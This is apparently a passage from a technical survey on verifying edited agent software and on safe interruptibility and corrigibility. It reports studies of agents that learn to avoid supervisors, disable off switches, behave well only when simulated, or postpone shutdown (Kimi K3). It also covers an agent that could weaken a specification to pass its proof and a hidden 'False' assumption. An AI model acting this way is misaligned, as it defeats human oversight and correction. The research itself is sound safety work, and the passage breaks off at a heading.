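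After an interruption, the agent may not know whether a payment went through. It can make retrying safe by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique code that lets the provider recognise and ignore a repeated request. GraphFlow's guarantee about retries depends on outside services supporting something like this, but some don't.

### Undoing actions and choosing where to stop

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier state. Many actions can't be rolled back, so the agent can only take a new action to compensate for them. For example, it can ask a customer to return a refund, but it can't make someone forget an email. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

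In Qin and colleagues' simulation, rollback succeeded 53.3% of the time overall. It succeeded in 88–92% of attempts for actions that could be rolled back, but some of the robot's actions had no rollback. Simulated rates are weak evidence about real robots. Still, a designer who relies on rollback has to show that it works for each action, and approval has to come before any action for which it doesn't.

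A *safe stopping point* is a moment when the invariant holds and no action is half finished. The agent can check for a stop request at each of these points. The shop could then prove that after someone presses stop, no new action begins and the current one finishes or is reversed within, say, 10 seconds. A gate can block new actions immediately by refusing every new call, but the time limit depends on the tools and on outside services. The Airlock similarly runs one tool at a time and waits for each to finish. If a contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts the agreed closing procedure, such as refunding a deposit, while there is still time to complete it.

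Pausing an agent can also break an invariant. If someone pauses it after it reads an order's total but before it pays, and an employee makes a refund in the meantime, the agent resumes with an outdated total. Locking the order prevents this, but a long pause would then block the employee from making the refund. A *lease*, a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, lets the employee in once it expires. The invariant still holds as long as the agent must renew the lease and read the total again before it pays.

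Sometimes waiting for a safe stopping point is more dangerous than stopping immediately, for example if the tool in use is deleting the shop's records. Someone should then cut the tool off at once, even if this leaves a transfer half finished. Before restarting the agent, the shop has to check its records against the bank's and correct them, because the proof assumes that the invariant holds at the start.

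## Editing verified software and approving its specification

Before restarting an interrupted agent, the shop's engineers may also want to change the software, for example by fixing the step that went wrong, raising a limit or installing a new version of a library. After any such edit, they have to find out which of their proofs still apply to the software they run.

### What a proof applies to

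A machine-checked proof applies to one exact program and one exact specification, and a particular version of a checker has accepted it. If someone edits the program or the specification, the match between them is unproven until the checker accepts a proof for the new pair. A new version of the checker may also reject an old proof, or reveal that an earlier version accepted an invalid one.

The program includes the libraries it calls, even if its developers have not edited them. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers write specifications as comments in Python code. It translates the code into Dafny or Lean, two languages with proof checkers. Some of its integrations keep hashes of the source code, the proof and the libraries. If a hash no longer matches, the tool does not load the saved safety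 checks until someone refreshes the proof.

A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, but a proof about the compiled code doesn't need this assumption. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about compiled code that cover security properties of 123 open-source libraries. But a different compiler version may produce different compiled code from the same source, and that code needs its own check.

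### Edits that spread to other code

Suppose the shop's agent uses this function to decide how much to pay. Here `total` is what the shop has already refunded on the order, and `request` is the amount the language model proposes.

```
def refund(total, request):
    # assumes:    0 <= total <= 100  and  request >= 0
    # guarantees: result >= 0  and  total + result <= 100
    return min(request, 100 - total)
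```

The proof is short. The result is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is 100 − total, so total + result is at most 100. Under the assumptions neither number is negative, so the result isn't negative either.

Another part of the agent calls this function, adds the result to the order's total and must keep that total at or below 100. The caller's proof uses only the function's contract (the two comment lines). An engineer can therefore rewrite the last line without affecting that proof, as long as the new version provably meets the same contract.

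| Edit | Does the function still meet its old contract? | What the shop has to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing if the request is too large, instead of paying part of it | Yes | The function |
| Replace 100 with 50 in the last line | No, because a total of 80 can give a refund of −30 | The function, once an engineer has corrected it |
| Raise the limit to 200 in the last line and the guarantee | No | The function and every caller that relies on the limit of 100 |
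| Rewrite the last line so that it works only for whole-dollar requests | No, because the function now assumes more | The function and every caller, which must now supply whole dollars |

Even lowering the limit, which looks like the safest of these edits, can introduce a bug, because some orders may already have a total above 50 when the new version starts. For an order at 80 dollars, the function would return −30 and the agent might try to charge the customer. The checker would reject this version. The engineer could fix it by returning zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative number. The corrected function meets the old contract, so no caller needs a new proof.

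Once the engineer raises the limit, the caller can leave an order at 150 dollars. The next time it calls the function, that order breaks the assumption that the total is at most 100. The engineer has to change that assumption too, and then check all the code that is supposed to satisfy it.

An edit that leaves every caller's proof intact can still affect customers. If 50 dollars remain under the cap and the model proposes 60, the original function pays 50, but the version that refuses large requests pays nothing. Both satisfy the contract, because it sets only a maximum. Lwin therefore treats compatibility as a separate property. The new version must accept every input that the old version accepts, and must return the same value or raise the same kind of error. Without the requirement to accept the old inputs, an engineer could prove compatibility by making the new version refuse every difficult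 case.

In the main example, developers of the web framework Django had rewritten a function that converts numbers to base 36. The old version produced the digits from left to right and the new one from right to left, but VeriPy proved that both return the same text for every non-negative integer and the same error for every negative one. For a function that standardises Python package names, VeriPy found a counterexample. With validation on, the old version accepts "foo" followed by a line break and the new version rejects it. The change may well be an improvement, but a person has to decide whether it is.

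Lwin first compared ten pairs of old and new versions. The tool proved four compatible, though in two of those the function's code had not changed. It found counterexamples for one pair, reached no conclusion on another, and could not handle the remaining four.

### Proofs that break when the program does not

*Refactoring* changes how code is written without changing what it does. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether proofs survive it. They applied five mechanical rewrites to small Lean programs and kept only the 458 rewritten versions that Lean could prove gave the same results as the originals on every input. They then ran the old proofs, unchanged, on the new versions, using 46 proofs written by people and proofs from three AI models specialised in Lean.

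| Rewrite | Human-written proofs that still worked | AI-written proofs that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Turn "if c then A else B" into "if not c then B else A" | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b for b + a | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 20–25% |
| Move the whole calculation into a helper function | 2.2% | 10–25% |
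| All rewrites | 47.9% | 59.3–64.6% |

The overall figures are inflated because every proof still worked after the temporary-name rewrite. Excluding that rewrite, only 11.5% of the human-written proofs and 32.0–43.8% of the AI-written ones still worked.

In each of these failures, the program was still correct, since Lean had proved that it behaved as before, but the steps in the proof failed. A typical human-written proof begins by replacing the function's name with its definition. After an engineer moves the calculation into a helper function, this step produces a call to the helper instead of the calculation that the next steps were written for, so those steps fail.

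Many of these failures are easy to repair. Mandiga and Li repaired 109 of the 139 failures to which their fix could apply by adding the helper's name to one existing step of the proof. The fix worked for 51 of 54 failures in human-written proofs and 58 of 85 in AI-written ones. A proof that fails after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit was wrong. The shop still has to repair the proof before relying on the guarantee, because a proof can fail in the same way when the edit has introduced an error.

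The comparison between people and AI deserves less weight. Mandiga and Li found that AI-written proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often than human-written ones on the same tasks, all of them short. But the people wrote their proofs to check the quality of a benchmark and had no reason to make them last. The AI models were also small by current standards, and each found a valid proof for only 14–16% of the tasks in five attempts.

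### Proving that the guarantee carries over

Mandiga and Li deliberately kept the proof that the two versions were equivalent separate from the proof they were testing. A developer can use the equivalence proof directly. If the new program gives the same result as the old one on every input, and the old one meets its specification, then the new one meets it too, and the developer doesn't have to repair the original proof.

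Two programs don't have to be equivalent for this to work. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use refinement between programs, which resembles refinement between contracts. Program α refines program β if every state that α can reach from a given start is also a state that β can reach from there. In symbols, with α ≤ β for refinement and [α]φ for "φ holds after every run of α", the rule is

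α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ).

If β never reaches an unsafe state, α can't reach one either.

Prebet and Platzer's programs describe software together with physical motion. In one example, a car must stop before a position m. The simplest starting point is an idealised controller that detects the exact moment when the car reaches the last point from which it can still stop. A real computer can't monitor the car continuously, so a realistic controller checks at least once every T seconds and has to brake earlier. They turn the idealised controller into the realistic one in four steps and prove that each step preserves safety. The condition for accelerating becomes the inequality for the car at the stop sign, with T in place of ε. Most of the new reasoning concerns the local question of whether the car can pass the last safe braking point before the next check.

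The method also shortened a proof about ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system. Its safe regions have two descriptions. One refers to every future moment and is easier to reason about, while the other is fast enough to compute on board. The two are equivalent only under certain conditions on the starting state, so neither can simply replace the other. Transferring the safety proof between them took over 200 proof commands by hand and 16 with the new method.

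A formal rule is useful here because intuition about which edits are harmless is unreliable. Suppose an engineer adds a variable, initially 0, that nothing else in the program uses. The new lines stop the program if the variable isn't 0, and otherwise set it to 1. They don't affect anything else if they run once, but inside a loop they stop the program on the second pass. In the shop's agent, such an edit would preserve the refund cap but leave every customer after the first without an answer.

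Prebet and Platzer point out that refinement can't directly justify an edit that adds behaviour. Many edits that let people intervene do this. If an engineer adds an override button to a controller, the system can reach states that the old program could not, so the old proof doesn't carry over. The designer has to isolate the new behaviour and prove it safe separately, or accept a weaker guarantee.

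### AI agents that maintain proofs

If AI agents can write a new proof after every edit, it matters less whether the old proof still holds. Lwin tested whether they can, using six Python functions whose specifications a person had reviewed. An AI wrote twelve updates to the functions, and for each update an agent running GPT-6 Astra had three attempts to prove that the new version met its specification and was compatible with the old version. In half of the trials, the agent could see the old proof.

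Agents with the old proof succeeded in 14 of 24 trials, and those without it in 10 of 24. The whole difference came from the function that standardises package names, where the old proof happened to show how VeriPy represents text patterns. When Lwin gave this information to both groups, each group succeeded at the first attempt in all four of its trials. The old proof seems to have been useful mainly as documentation. Most of the other failures came from missing type annotations or from Python features that the tool didn't handle properly.

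Updates from real projects were much harder to test. In one search, Lwin looked for twelve changes in the histories of four projects and found three that qualified. Only one of these, from the web library Werkzeug, reached the proof stage. The agent had three attempts in each of four trials and never produced a proof. The new code used text operations that VeriPy didn't yet support. Lwin also ran the two versions and found that, given a single space, the old one returned an empty text and the new one returned the space. No number of attempts could have produced the proof, because the versions were not compatible.

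VeriPy reports "unsupported", "inconclusive" and "counterexample" as separate results so that an engineer can tell whether an attempt failed because the tool lacked a feature, the agent missed a proof or the edit changed the program's behaviour. None of these results supports the old guarantee, but each requires different work.

### Retrained and compressed networks

A proof about a neural network applies to its exact weights, the numbers it learned in training. A proven property may no longer hold after *fine-tuning*, which trains the network further on new examples, or *quantising*, which rounds its weights so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware.

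Suppose the shop uses a network with a single neuron to suggest what share of an order's price to refund. It takes three scores a, b and c between 0 and 1 and calculates

0.262a + 0.257b + 0.461c.

The largest possible output is 0.98, so the network's suggestion never exceeds the full price. If an engineer rounds the weights to one decimal place, they become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The largest possible output is then 1.1, or 110% of the price, even though no weight has changed by more than 0.043.

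The old proof can still save some work, because it leaves a margin of 0.02. If no weight changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most 3δ, so the property still holds after any edit that changes each weight by at most 0.0066. Rounding the weights to two decimal places meets this condition, since it changes each one by at most 0.005. Fine-tuning has no such limit, although the engineer could impose one by undoing larger changes. In a network with many layers, each layer can amplify the changes from the one before, so this simple kind of bound usually becomes too loose to be useful.

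Other methods reuse more of the old proof. Many networks consist of neurons that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise output the input unchanged. A verifier can split the problem into cases by whether a neuron's input is negative, and keep splitting until it can settle every case. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues start from the splits that worked for the old network. The verifier must still settle every case with the new weights, so the result is a full proof about the edited network. This was on average 2.4 times as fast as existing methods for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones.

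Engineers who quantise a network have to verify the version they will use. A network is robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that a quantised network can be robust with fewer bits per weight but not with more.

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with a language model. For an agent built on a language model, it is usually better to prove a property that doesn't depend on the weights, such as the refund cap.

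### Judging whether the specification is right

A checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but a person has to judge whether the specification expresses what people wanted. An engineer's mistake in approving a refund specification may affect every later refund, unlike an employee's mistake in approving a single refund.

Reviewers can find gaps in a specification by looking for bad programs that would satisfy it, as well as by checking whether the formula looks right. The refund function's contract, for example, still permits an agent that never pays anyone. A reviewer could close this gap by requiring the result to equal min(request, 100 − total).

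*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) reports what reviewers found when an AI wrote both the formal statements and the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 translated two informal proofs, one written by a person and one by another AI agent, into the proof assistant Isabelle. Both proofs concern an algorithm in Isabelle that decides which type labels can be left out of a printed formula without making it ambiguous. The researchers wrote no Isabelle code.

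Isabelle accepted the AI's first translation of the human proof. A reviewer then noticed that the AI had stated assumptions about a test in the algorithm before defining the test. Without a definition, the assumptions could apply to anything, including things that don't satisfy them. Suppose the shop assumes that "approved" is true of every refund a manager signs and false of every refund above 100 dollars, but never defines "approved". The two assumptions contradict each other as soon as a manager signs a refund of 150 dollars. Nobody had derived a contradiction in the Isabelle experiment, and the AI corrected the flaw in the next round.

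The translation of the AI-written proof needed more correction. At first, its two main theorems described an abstract version of the algorithm instead of the algorithm's actual output. Another mismatch remained in the final version despite repeated comments from reviewers. The claim in the text covered any order of processing the labels, but the formal version fixed one order. The AI that wrote the informal proof also reviewed its own work, finding some errors but missing others that a human reviewer caught, including a vacuously true statement.

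A tool can catch some of these problems by comparing the theorem someone proved with the theorem they meant to prove. Lwin found that a helper file in Lean could add the hidden assumption "False" to a theorem. Lean then correctly accepted "if False, then the contract holds", and VeriPy reported that the contract held. Lwin changed VeriPy to reject such files. Axiom, which used AI agents to verify cryptographic circuits, uses a program called the Lean comparator to check that its agents proved the intended theorems and not different ones. Such a comparison protects a specification that people have already approved, but it can't show whether they should have approved it.

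### An assumption left over from an earlier version

An assumption can also be correct at first and become wrong after an edit. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) reports such a case in CertiGC, a verified garbage collector, which frees memory that other programs no longer need. CertiGC groups objects by age and often cleans up only the young ones. Its original proof assumed that an old object never points to a younger one. This was true as long as programs couldn't change an object after creating it.

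The developers then extended the collector to programs that do change their objects. An old object could now point to a young one, and the collector might delete the young one while it was still in use. To prevent this, the new version keeps a list of all pointers from old objects to young ones. The invariant changed from "there are no such pointers" to "every such pointer is on the list".

OpenAI's Codex proposed the new invariant and did much of the remaining proof work, with 415 prompts from a person over 12 days. On 29 April 2026, the checker accepted the main theorem. Two days later, an audit compared the theorem's assumptions with the collector's specification and found that the specification still prohibited old objects from pointing to young ones. Every proof had passed, so the checker's approval alone did not reveal that the guarantee excluded exactly the programs the extension was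 for.

Wang's rules let the AI add or change *lemmas*, the intermediate results in a proof, without asking, but required it to discuss any new or changed definition. It could add a precondition to the collector's specification only with concrete evidence that the program needed it. This division is sensible because the checker rejects false lemmas but can accept a wrong definition or an unnecessary precondition that changes what the final theorem means. The AI could propose the new invariant, but a person who understood the collector had to decide whether it was the right one. Wang also rejected shortcuts that would have put the collector's private records into the public theorem to make the proof easier.

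This was a single project without a comparison group, so it can't show how often such an audit finds something. It does suggest holding one whenever an edit allows behaviour that was previously impossible, to look for assumptions that were true only because of the old restriction. The shop would need such an audit if it let employees make refunds by hand for the first time, since its records might no longer be complete.

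### How well people review formal statements

The available evidence suggests that people are unreliable at judging formal specifications. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to judge whether temporal logic specifications for a game of capture the flag would keep a player out of harm and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to accept specifications, so they did worse on the invalid ones, which a reviewer most needs to catch. Participants who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

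A game with unfamiliar rules is a harsh test, and engineers who know their own system and can run tests may do much better. Comparable measurements for such engineers are hard to find. An organisation could make its own by planting errors in specifications and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as the shop could test its managers with fake refund requests.

Concrete examples probably help reviewers find errors in a specification. In Lwin's work on real updates, an AI had to supply examples with each specification it proposed. In one round, two proposals passed an AI's review and reached a human reviewer. The reviewer rejected one, a specification for a function that reads times of day, because it allowed two inputs with mixed separators that the existing function rejects. Such an error is much easier to see in a list of accepted and rejected inputs than in a formula. For the refund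 function, a reviewer could ask for the result when the total is 0, 99 and 100, and when the request is exactly the amount left.

### Millions of lines of proof

AI now produces far more proof than anyone could realistically read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a project on 123 libraries that Anthropic carried out with the verification company Theorem. Reading all the lines at one a second, eight hours every working day, would take a person about 25 years. The checker goes through the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the specifications, the definitions they depend on and the assumptions. Anthropic says the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Attempts at proof can therefore be valuable even when they fail.

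How much people still have to read depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The theorem itself fits on one line, so a mathematician can quickly compare the formal version with the familiar one. A security property that takes the same form in many libraries may also be quick to review. A full description of what a refund system should do is much longer, and people may disagree about it.

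According to a paper from Anthropic, most of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is machine-written, and Mathlib, Lean's community library, would not accept it in its current form. The theorem is no less certain as a result, and it will never need an update. A proof that nobody can maintain is a bigger problem for software that people edit every week, unless an AI can easily write a new proof after each edit. In that case, people would have to maintain the specification rather than the proof.

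People outside a project may know only a summary of what it proved. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it had partnered with the security company Nethermind to verify the correctness of all the core "chips" (software components) in SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) later explained more precisely that the verification had established some strong security properties for certain parts of the system. A customer who had seen only the announcement could easily have thought that more had been proved.

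### A procedure for releasing an edited system

The shop can organise its releases in four steps:

1. *Tie the proof to a version.* Record hashes of the program, its libraries, its settings and the specification, along with the version of the checker. If the proof concerns a neural network, include the weights.
2. *Check again after every change.* Run the checker on the edited component. If its contract has changed and the new contract doesn't refine the old one, check every caller too.
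3. *Review the specification separately.* Give a person other than the author the changes to the specification, definitions and assumptions, with examples of what the new version permits and forbids. The reviewer should also ask whether the assumptions about employees still hold.
4. *Refuse to release on a mismatch.* Just before the release, an automatic gate compares the hashes of what is about to run with those in the record. It blocks the release if they differ, if the checker has not accepted the proof or if nobody has approved the current specification.

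The release gate should use a stored copy of the approved specification that the AI agent writing the proofs can't edit. Otherwise the agent could weaken the specification until its proof succeeds and then record the new specification's hash. The gate also has to reject an edit when the proof check is inconclusive, even though the edit may be correct.

The shop should check the running system's state as well as the code, because some existing orders may exceed a lower cap. The engineers can finish those orders under the old version or write an invariant that allows for them.

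Sometimes the shop can't wait for a proof, for instance when attackers are already exploiting a flaw and a correction is ready. It may then be right to release the correction without one, but the shop should record that the guarantee is suspended, as it would when switching off a safety filter. The record should name the person who decided, the unproven properties and a deadline for proving them again. Until then, the shop could have employees pay all refunds by hand, or limit the agent to amounts the shop can afford to lose.

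## Systems that learn from human interruptions

When an engineer edits the software, the shop knows to recheck its proofs, but a system that keeps learning can change at any time, and it learns partly from people's interventions. If employees often stop the refund agent on expensive orders and the shop trains it on the results, the agent may learn to avoid those orders, even when the customers deserve a refund.

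The 100-dollar cap still holds after this kind of learning because its proof doesn't rely on any facts about the language model. A learned filter offers less protection. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated such a filter.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to switch it off and carry it in. The robot loses its reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside. This can happen even though the designers chose the right rewards, because the interruptions changed the task.

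### Safe interruptibility

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. While it lasts, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as "stop moving". In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

θI(s)π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a | s),

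where π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the interruption policy, I(s) is the chance of a call to interrupt, and θ is the chance that the agent obeys the call.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't change the policy it converges to. More exactly, for every pattern of interruptions and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule on which θ rises to 1 and π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

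### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward for taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over all actions b available in s′. Sarsa makes the update

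Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a loading bay or a corridor. The corridor is worth 7. In the bay, the robot can deliver for a reward of 10 or stop for a reward of 0. Half the time, a supervisor forces it to stop. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.1, and suppose both algorithms currently value the bay at 10. The robot enters the bay and the supervisor stops it. Q-learning uses the reward for the best available action, so its new value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. Sarsa uses the reward for the forced stop, so its new value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Over many trips, Sarsa's estimate settles around 5.

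| Algorithm | Value of the bay | Value of the corridor | Route learned | Average reward with interruptions | Average reward if interruptions end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 7 | Bay | 5 | 10 |
| Sarsa | 5 | 7 | Corridor | 7 | 7 |

Sarsa learns to avoid the place where the supervisor interrupts it, and would do so at any interruption rate above 30%. The robot then works where nobody is watching, though the supervisor may have had a good reason to watch it. Because avoiding interruptions also earns Sarsa more reward than Q-learning, an engineer who looked only at rewards would think Sarsa was the better algorithm.

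The Q-learning result also depends on the log recording the action the robot carried out. If the supervisor made the robot stop but the log shows that it chose to deliver and received nothing, Q-learning will estimate the value of delivery in the bay as 5, and the robot will switch to the corridor too.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safe Sarsa* repairs Sarsa with a small change. It draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even when a person has forced a different action. After the forced stop, Safe Sarsa would normally use the value of delivering, so the bay keeps its value of 10.

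### What the theorem requires

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rates for each table entry must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, even as its share of random exploratory actions shrinks to zero.

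Interruptions can prevent this exploration. If the supervisor stopped the robot every time it entered the bay, the robot could never discover that delivering there is worth 10. The theorem therefore requires θ to rise slowly. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent obeys 90% of calls to interrupt after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000.

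On this schedule, the agent ignores some presses of the stop button early in training by design. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the agent works near a person. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules are designed to handle an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster schedule may be enough in practice.

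The theorem describes only the policy the agent eventually reaches, so it sets no limit on how much the agent avoids interruptions after, say, a million steps.

### The cost of ignoring interventions

How a learning algorithm responds to interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit. Earlier researchers thought Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently because Sarsa learns the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt show that this isn't the reason, since Safe Sarsa also learns about its own policy and yet ignores interruptions.

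They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. Sarsa learned to disable it, and so did an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa left the switch alone. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignored the damage to their later actions, just as they ignored interruptions.

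In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the agent cheated in the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor stopped them every time. Langlois and Everitt consider these two agents arguably preferable, despite their lower rewards, because their behavior makes the faulty reward obvious.

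### Several learners

In a system with several agents, one agent can learn from another's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Bob's car can therefore learn to follow too closely. Adam's car would still obey the brake, but he is now afraid to use it. A proof that covered only his car's response to the brake would not rule this out.

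El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that an agent's update not depend on the chance of interruption, given the current values, the state and the actions taken. Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent can observe all the others' actions. An agent that sees only its own actions can mistake the effects of another agent's interruption for the normal behaviour of the world. They fix this by signalling each interruption to all the agents and removing the affected steps from the training data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their method leaves the transition probabilities as they would be without interruptions.

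### Interrupting through a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the interrupt button, the software connects the agent's sensors and commands to a simulation, where the agent continues to work and earn rewards. Meanwhile, the person moves the real robot to safety.

They tested this on a Q-learning agent that earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. With an ordinary button, the agent learned to disable the button before going to work. It earned 9,945 points per trial, compared with 9,967 for an agent that nobody interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem did not rule this out, presumably because the agent's data recorded the interruption as an event in the world. With the simulation, the agent received the full 9,967 points and never disabled the button, although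 the real robot spent 263 steps away from its workplace.

When the agent returns to reality, it loses reward if it has to walk back to work. Riedl and Harrison therefore let a non-learning copy of the agent drive the robot back before they reconnect the agent. When they left out this step, in a slightly different grid, the agent disabled the button every time.

The paper offers no proof. The method fails if the agent can inspect or change the code that switches its sensors. The agent may also learn to seek interruptions if the work is easier in the simulation.

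### Learning about interruptions and reasoning about them

A system can resist a stop without having experienced one. Riedl and Harrison's agent left the button alone when interruptions began only after training, because it had no experience of losing reward. But a system that can plan may work out from a description of the button that it can't finish its task once someone presses it.

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats interruptibility as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader property of letting people correct what they see as their mistakes in building an agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. A capable agent is likely to know about both.

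Language models already give reasons for not stopping. In tests reported in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K3 verified that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". The researchers had inserted the request into a recorded conversation, so the model had not learned from earlier interruptions in that session.

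### Proofs that an agent accepts correction

One approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want. In the *off-switch game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), such an agent has a reason to leave its off switch working, because a person's decision to use it is evidence about what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that this result holds only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the agent models the person's decisions as sufficiently rational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) adds that private information can lead even an agent that shares the person's aims to resist shutdown.

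Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not rely on this uncertainty. The agent has five separate scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It maximises their weighted sum, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 2α₁. This must exceed anything the agent could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task by not waiting:

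2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅,

where B is the largest possible task score. If B is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, waiting gains 20 and the other side comes to 19.

With this and two similar conditions, Nayebi proves that in a single round the agent always waits for approval, however irrational the person is. A separate proof that people benefit assumes *vigilance*, meaning that the person switches the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown. Someone who isn't vigilant may approve everything, so the agent's waiting doesn't by itself ensure that people benefit.

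The theorem for several rounds is much weaker, because later rewards could outweigh the penalty for not waiting now. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed

2γ(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)/(1 − γ).

One of these margins is at most α₄, and the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. The agent then gives a reward two rounds away less than 2% of the weight it gives an immediate one. The bound on the chance of failure also multiplies the learning and planning errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. With γ below 1/9, this factor is over 7,000 for five rounds and over 400 million for ten, so the theorem gives little assurance about a long session.

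Nayebi also proves two impossibility results. First, no single reward can secure all the required behaviour in every environment that has a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and disasters that the reward scores as positive. Second, no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program would solve the *halting problem*, which is unsolvable, because for any program P, someone could build an agent that misbehaves exactly if P finishes. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents, and Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

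Hudson's method changes what the agent is rewarded for. The agent gains the ability to refuse a stop at no cost. Its reward for an action is then the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all stops, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards. For the delivery robot, suppose disabling the supervisor's button first costs 1 point:

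| Option | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bay and refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Use the bay and accept stops | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the button, use the bay and accept stops | 9 | 9 + δ |
| Use the corridor and accept stops | 7 | 7 + δ |

The best option is now to use the bay and accept stops. Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce performance before the first stop request. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include preserving itself, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Disabling the button must also have some downside for the agent, since the method does not strictly discourage blocking a stop in ways that have none.

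Hudson also proves an impossibility result. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, the prospect of an interruption partway through an action can leave its choices unchanged only if its reward depends on the action and the current state, not on what happens next. Designers therefore can't keep the prospect of interruption from affecting such an agent's choices if they reward results directly.

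A third approach is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes grid-world experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which this worked almost perfectly, but objects that if pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, the agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however much more it could achieve in five. Thorstad also questions whether agents are as likely to resist shutdown as some theorems suggest. An emphatic request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to shut down.

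### What applies to language models

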